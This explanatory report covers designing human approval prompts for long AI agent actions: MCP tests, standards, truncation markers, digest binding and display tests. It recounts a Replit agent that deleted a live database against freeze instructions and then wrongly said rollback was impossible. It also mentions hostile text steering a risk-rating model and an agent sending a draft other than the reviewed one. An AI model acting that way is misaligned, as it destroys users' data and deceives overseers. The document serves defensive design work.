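The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a set of automated conformance tests for software that uses it. A library must pass all of them for the top tier of official support and 80% for the second. SEP-2484, a later proposal, requires a conformance test for any new rule that changes how software communicates through the protocol before the rule becomes final. But MCP allows exclusions for requirements about "client rendering", which is how an application displays information. The testing requirement also doesn't apply to rules that were already final when it took effect.

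A new display rule could therefore become final without a test, and a library could pass every test even if an application built on it cut off installation commands. This is partly because the tests examine messages between programs and can't check what a dialog displays. A separate test could install a server with a long command, capture the screen and check that the last argument is visible. SEP-1024 warns that clients may implement its controls incorrectly, and it came without a reference implementation for developers to compare their work against.

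Outside security researchers have done much of the checking. Oasis Security found the hidden fields in VS Code, and Wiz found the prompts that named the wrong file. Such researchers can examine any product they can install, but they choose their own targets and usually publish after the product has reached its users. They also look for attacks, so they may not be interested in a display that hides an agent's mistake, even if that happens more often.

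Article 14 will have the strongest enforcement. Most providers of high-risk systems in the listed areas will assess their own compliance, but national authorities can investigate and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, the higher limit applies. Amazon's and OWASP's advice has no comparable penalty, so a company that adopts it has to test its own screens.

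| Document | Scope | Binding or advisory | What it requires on length | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delimarsky's SEP-1024 | One-click installation of local MCP servers | Binding on clients that follow MCP | The exact command "without truncation", with all arguments | Whether scrolling is enough, and whether "parameters" includes environment variables |
| Model Context Protocol on ordinary tool calls | Calls to tools on MCP servers | Advisory: clients "should" show inputs | Nothing | How much of a long input to show |
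| Cloudscape Design System | Interfaces that follow Amazon's design guidance | Advisory | Commands in full, in a code block if longer than about 40 characters | The height of the code block, and which tool parameters stay visible |
| Agent Payments Protocol, first version | Purchases by agents | Binding on companies that adopt it | Nothing specific | How to show a long cart on a small screen |
| OWASP on excessive agency | Applications built on language models | Advisory | Nothing | What the approval screen contains |
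| OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer guides | Applications built with their toolkits | Advisory | Left to the developer | Which arguments to show, and how |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Binding law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Nothing specific | How much a person must see for oversight to be effective |

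## How to present an action too long for the screen

SEP-1024 requires a client to show an installation command in full, but it doesn't specify how to lay out a 38-line command in a 12-line window. A design team has to decide where the displayed text comes from, what goes at the top, how to mark gaps, when the reviewer must open them, how to link the reviewer's answer to the action, and what to do with summaries.

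### Build the display from the stored action

An approval prompt can take its text from the stored tool call or from the agent's account of that call. The stored call is better because it determines what runs, while the agent's account can be wrong even if nobody means to deceive the reviewer. A lecture from UT Austin describes an agent on the programming service Replit that erased a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. The agent then reported that it couldn't roll back the change, but a restore worked.

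Kodathala and colleagues tested automated reviewers, with no human participants. The reviewers refused far more harmful requests when trusted software built the display from the actual call than when the agent described the call.

Even the stored call can lack the important part. The Replit agent ran `npm run db:push`, which at 15 characters would fit in any prompt. The command applied a migration, a prepared set of changes to a database. According to the lecture, no human saw the exact migration before it ran. If a command's effect depends on a file, the prompt should show the file's contents or warn that they are not shown.

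*Action Evidence Boundary* (2026), an IETF draft that is not yet an internet standard, defines a reviewable version of the action. The system that will carry out the action builds this version from its own reading of the call and from "system-of-record facts", meaning entries in the official database. For the earlier `cancel_order` call, the system could look up order 123 and add the customer, the goods and the price, without taking any of these facts from the agent.

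The drawback is the amount of code. A business with 60 tools might need 60 small programs to turn calls into readable text, and somebody has to update them when the tools change. These programs can also have bugs, as in MITRE's example of an application that cleaned up the filename on screen but not the stored one. The prompt should therefore always give access to the raw call, so that a suspicious reviewer can compare it with the readable text.

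### Put the material fields first

The top of the prompt should show the targets and recipients, along with any amounts, deletions or permission changes, because these facts are the most likely to change the decision. Elastic, which sells security software, warns that a request without an explicit target can authorise far more than the reviewer intended.

The approval card by Kodathala and colleagues treats every recipient, account, web address and file path as a target, and lists all of them in the title, so nobody has to guess which address matters. For the earlier email with sales figures, the title would contain all eleven addresses, including the supplier's. The card also checks whether each recipient is new, which would draw attention to the supplier if the user had never written to it before. But a title with 200 addresses would fill the screen. Grouping the addresses by organisation,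 with outside organisations first, would probably work better at that size.

For other fields, somebody has to decide in advance which ones are material. The IETF draft calls a field material if changing it can alter the consequence that the system is protecting, and each type of action has a definition that declares its material fields. A program can apply such a list without being told what the reviewer has in mind, but it will miss any risk that the list's writer overlooked. Suppose the list flags options containing the word "delete", but the deletion option in the program that copies the backups is called `--mirror`. The prompt would then present a deletion as an ordinary copy.

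Microsoft acknowledges this limit in its toolkit for controlling agents. The toolkit combines pattern rules with a classifier that looks for dangerous goals however the agent words them, but Microsoft tells users they must review the sample rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is wary of leaving the classification to a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the request, because hostile text could lead the model to rate the risk as low. It recommends treating fixed rules as the authority, with a model's assessment as an optional addition that the rules check again. A simple way to apply this to a display is to let a model add warnings but never remove them.

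The best layout also depends on the kind of output. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes separate browser pages for different kinds. An email appears in full, and the user can edit or delete each paragraph or ask for a new version. A plan appears as a series of cards labelled by type, such as file operations or code to run. For a code change, the page shows the command, an explanation, a list of affected files and a diff. The user can also expand any file to see the change in context, which would reveal details such as a permission check 30 lines above the edit.

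In one demonstration, Claude Code was planning how to train an image-recognition model. The terminal prompted the user to choose a software framework without showing the steps that would follow. AgentClick showed the whole plan, and before training began, the user added an instruction to save the model every ten epochs (passes through the training data).

AgentClick gets the content of its pages from the agent, which submits a proposal, waits for the user's answer and then acts on it. Existing agents can therefore use AgentClick by following written instructions, with no code changes. But if an agent submits one draft and sends another, the user will have reviewed the wrong text, however clear the layout. Filling the pages from the stored call would fix this, but it would require connecting AgentClick to each agent's tools. Zhuang and colleagues tested their system with three walkthroughs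 and no controlled user study, so it remains unknown whether the pages help reviewers catch more problems.

### Mark every omission

A good truncation marker shows how much text is hidden and what it contains, and reveals that text when clicked. "120 more `--skip` entries, 2,878 characters" is more useful than an ellipsis because a reviewer worried about the list of skipped files knows where to click.

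When a value is too long for the card, Kodathala and colleagues truncate it and add a control to expand it and a line that warns of the risk. They replace long runs of blank characters with a marker that gives their number, so a reviewer can tell the end of a command from a large empty space in the middle. They also flag other characters that don't print normally and show them as visible codes.

In a 12-line window, each gap marker takes up one line. A command with eight gaps would leave only four lines for its content, so it would be better to merge some gaps or move the whole command to a larger view.

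A label such as Zed's "1 more line" gives only the size of a gap, which is a poor guide to its importance. Describing the contents helps only if the description is right. A wrong description is worse than a plain count because it gives the reviewer a reason not to look. Before an interface labels a gap "120 more `--skip` entries", it has to check that all 120 are `--skip` entries and that none makes the computer do something else. If the check fails, the interface should show the unexpected part.

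### Require opening, split the action or refuse it

Opening the hidden part can be optional if the interface has identified that part as routine and a mistake would be easy to undo. Otherwise, the interface can keep the approve button inactive until the reviewer has opened the hidden part. This guarantees that the text has been on the screen, but reviewers may learn to open and scroll without reading.

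Suppose one reviewer in ten opens hidden text voluntarily and refuses the command 80% of the time after seeing a dangerous flag. The overall refusal rate is then 8%. Now suppose the product makes the other nine open the text too, and they refuse only 5% of the time, about the rate that Anthropic's testers reached after 50 or more prompts. The overall rate rises to 12.5% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05). Forced opening helps a little but adds a step for everyone. If the extra clicking also makes the careful reviewer careless, the gain shrinks, and it disappears if that reviewer's refusal rate falls to 35%.

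Products should therefore require reviewers to open the full action only when a mistake would be serious. AWS already sorts approvals similarly. Read-only operations need no approval, low-risk writes need one reviewer, and financial transactions belong to a higher tier. A product could make opening the full action optional in the middle tier and compulsory in the highest.

Another option is to split the action. The agent could first copy the backups, then request the deletion separately with a list of the files it would remove. The second prompt would contain little besides the deletion, so reviewers would have less to search through. Similarly, AgentClick lets users approve single blocks of a code diff.

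Splitting an action produces more prompts, which can make reviewers less attentive. It can also hide a danger that appears only when the steps are combined, as in the earlier invoice example. Some actions also fail if only part of them is approved. If a change renames a function in one file and updates every other file that uses it, approving only some of the blocks will break the program.

If the product can't show the material part and the agent can't split the action, the product should fail closed. On a phone, for example, it could refuse to accept an approval and ask the reviewer to continue on a larger screen. AegisAgent, a small open-source project, follows this principle. According to its notes on failing closed, the drawback is that a network fault or an unavailable approval service blocks high-risk actions that may be harmless, and developers have to apply the rule again whenever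 they add a feature because new code won't fail closed automatically.

An agent working overnight may have to wait until morning for approval because its user has only a phone at hand. If this happens often, the user may turn off approvals and stop reviewing actions at all. The product can reduce that risk by letting the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on the approval.

### Bind the approval to the action

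After the reviewer approves an action, the product must ensure that the same action runs. It usually does this with a cryptographic digest, a short code calculated from a piece of data. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters, whether the input is a 15-character command or a 3,000-character one. A tiny change to the input gives a very different digest. For example, the digest of `hello` begins with `2cf24dba`, while that of `Hello` begins with `185f8db3`. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest.

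An approval based on a digest works as follows:

1. The product saves the complete action, including the tool, its arguments and the working directory.
2. It writes the action in one fixed format.
3. It calculates the digest of that text.
4. It displays the saved action and, if the reviewer approves, stores the approval together with the digest.
5. Just before the action runs, it calculates the digest again from what is about to run.
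6. If the two digests match and nobody has used the approval before, the action runs. Otherwise, nothing does.

Step 2 is necessary because programs can write the same action in different ways. One might put a payment's amount before the payee and another after, or one might write the amount as `250` and another as `250.0`. A person would see the same payment, but the digests would differ. AegisAgent's *ADR-0003* (2026), a design record, covers four implementations in different programming languages that must produce identical bytes for the same action, so it specifies a fixed form for the data instead of relying on each language's defaults.

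Microsoft uses this method in its Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project that Microsoft (2026) introduced in April. The project accepted ADR-0030, an architecture decision record on approvals, on June 11, 2026. As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the design binds a new approval to the digest of a particular action and rules out language models as approvers.

ADR 0030 leaves the approval card to the host, the application that uses the toolkit. A host could follow the design and still show only the first 80 characters of a command. Microsoft's choice is understandable, since the toolkit's developers can't know whether the card will appear on a phone, in a terminal or on a web page. But it means the developers of each application have to work out how to display long actions.

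Developers can also easily leave the digest out of one of a product's approval screens. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), from the documentation of a website management system, describes one approval screen that used a digest to detect whether the agent's request had changed since the reviewer read it, and a second, in a tool for trying things out, that didn't return a digest. If the same code failed to record who had approved an action, it logged a warning and let the action go ahead, so somebody could approve a destructive call without leaving a record of the decision.

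A matching digest proves that the command is unchanged, but the command's effect may still differ. If someone accidentally empties the backup command's source ten minutes after the approval, the digest still matches, but the command now deletes nearly everything in the destination. An approval deadline reduces this risk, and both Elastic and AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide* treat an expired approval as no approval. For a deletion this large, the product could also save the list of affected files with the action and check it again just before running the command.

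Exact binding can be inconvenient when a command contains the current time, because a retry one minute later has a new digest and needs another approval. Developers may want to leave such fields out of the digest, which is safe only if changing them can't matter.

Some designs also preserve evidence of the decision. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another draft, proposes a signed receipt that covers one exact action and can be checked by people outside the company. Bernstein's *Approval cards v2* describes a card that calculates a digest from the whole decision record, including the stated impact and the steps for undoing the action. An investigator can later establish what the card contained, but not how much of it fitted on the reviewer's screen. The card's action field contains the tool's name and a digest of its arguments. That digest identifies the arguments exactly, but people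 can't read them from it, so the reviewer also needs the arguments themselves.

### Label summaries and link them to the text

A summary can save a reviewer from working through technical details. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved fewer harmful requests when the prompt stated the action's consequence. The prompt should identify who or what wrote the summary. Bernstein limits the agent's stated intent to a fixed length, while Kodathala and colleagues label the agent's explanation as untrusted and keep it collapsed by default. Collapsed content is usually a concern, but collapsing the explanation is sensible because the reviewer shouldn't need it to find out what the action does.

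A description that trusted software builds from a command's arguments is more reliable than one written by a language model. For example, when a backup command includes a deletion flag, the software can always show "Deletes files in the destination that are missing from the source". A developer has to write a sentence for each flag, so a flag nobody anticipated won't have one. A language model can describe unfamiliar commands, but its description may be wrong.

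Each statement in a summary should link to the words that support it. If the reviewer selects "Deletes files", the interface could highlight `--delete-missing` in the command, which makes a false statement easy to catch. Links help less with omissions. A summary might correctly include "Copies files", linked to the right words, but leave out the deletion. The interface can make such omissions easier to notice by also highlighting any part of the command that no statement covers.

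Summaries of past work need the same treatment. During compaction, AgentClick lets the user edit the summary before saving it. A user who told the agent "don't push" could put the instruction back if the summary left it out. This works only if the user remembers the instruction, so a link to the original conversation is still useful.

### The backup command in 12 lines

The prompt below applies these choices to the 3,000-character command from the earlier calculation. The program and all names are invented, and each line fits within 80 columns.

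```text
DELETES files in archive-main that are missing from backups-2026
Copies from   backups-2026
Copies to     archive-main, in the account finance-prod
Runs in       /srv/backup
Skips         122 folders
Command       3,000 characters, 2,878 of them hidden
cloudcopy sync backups-2026 archive-main --skip tmp/ --skip cache/
> Open 120 more --skip entries (2,878 characters)
--delete-missing --account finance-prod --retry-limit 10
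Agent's description (unchecked): "Sync the nightly backups"
Allows this exact command once. Expires in 30 minutes.
Refuse   |   Approve (after you open the --skip entries)
```

This display shows only 122 characters of the command, about 4%, but it shows the deletion twice, in plain English at the top and as a flag near the end of the command. The original 12-line window showed up to 32% of the command but left out the deletion. The agent's description is accurate but omits the deletion, so a reviewer who read nothing else would not learn of it.

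The most important hidden text is the list of folders to skip. If the program also protects those folders from deletion and the agent has left `invoices-2019/` off the list, the command could delete the only remaining copy of those invoices. The reviewer therefore has to open the list before approving. Without the deletion flag, opening it could be optional, because a mistake would probably just create some unnecessary copies.

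A reviewer who opens the list may still not notice that a name is missing. If the team runs this command regularly, the product could compare the list with the last approved version and add "1 folder removed since the last run: `invoices-2019/`". That line would be more useful than the retry limit, which could then move into the hidden part.

The prompt also doesn't show how many files the command will delete, because the command doesn't contain that number. The product could get it by comparing the two storage areas first, which might take several minutes for a large archive. The reviewer also can't see whether `cloudcopy` reads other settings from a file or from environment variables, like those that VS Code's installation dialog once left out.

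### Tests before release

A product team can check most of this without recruiting test participants. The team submits a harmless command of the maximum length the product accepts, with a different test word at the beginning, middle and end. Each word should be visible or behind a marker that correctly shows how much text is hidden. The team should repeat the test with no line breaks, with hundreds of them, and with a long run of blank characters. The team has to inspect the rendered screen, which Zed's test didn't do. If the product also uses an automated reviewer, the team should check that reviewer's input for the same three words.

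To test the binding as well, the tester approves a harmless command, changes a single character in the stored action, and confirms that nothing runs. The tester also confirms that nothing runs with an expired approval or one that has already been used. Every approval screen needs its own test, including those in chat services and developer tools, or the team could miss a fault like the one in TYPO3.

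To test a narrow screen, the team can set the width to 40 columns, increase the text size and open each prompt on a real phone. At 40 columns, the prompt for the backup command grows from 12 lines to 21. If the phone shows only 12 lines, the screen ends partway through the marker for the hidden entries, and both buttons are further down. The deletion warning stays visible because it comes first. If it were in the agent's description or next to the buttons, the reviewer would have to scroll to find it.

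The last test checks whether different actions produce the same screen. Kodathala and colleagues include a similar check in the rules for their card, which also distinguish values that might otherwise look identical, such as the word "true" and a yes-or-no setting of true. A team can generate thousands of pairs of actions that differ in one detail, such as a recipient, a flag, the working directory or an environment variable, and compare pictures of the resulting prompts. With everything expanded, the two prompts in each pair should look different. In the collapsed view, two backup commands that differ only in the name of a skipped folder can look the same, so the test should confirm that the approve button stays inactive until the reviewer opens the list. If two prompts look the same but would send an email to different people, the team has found a fault that the reviewer can't correct by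 reading carefully.
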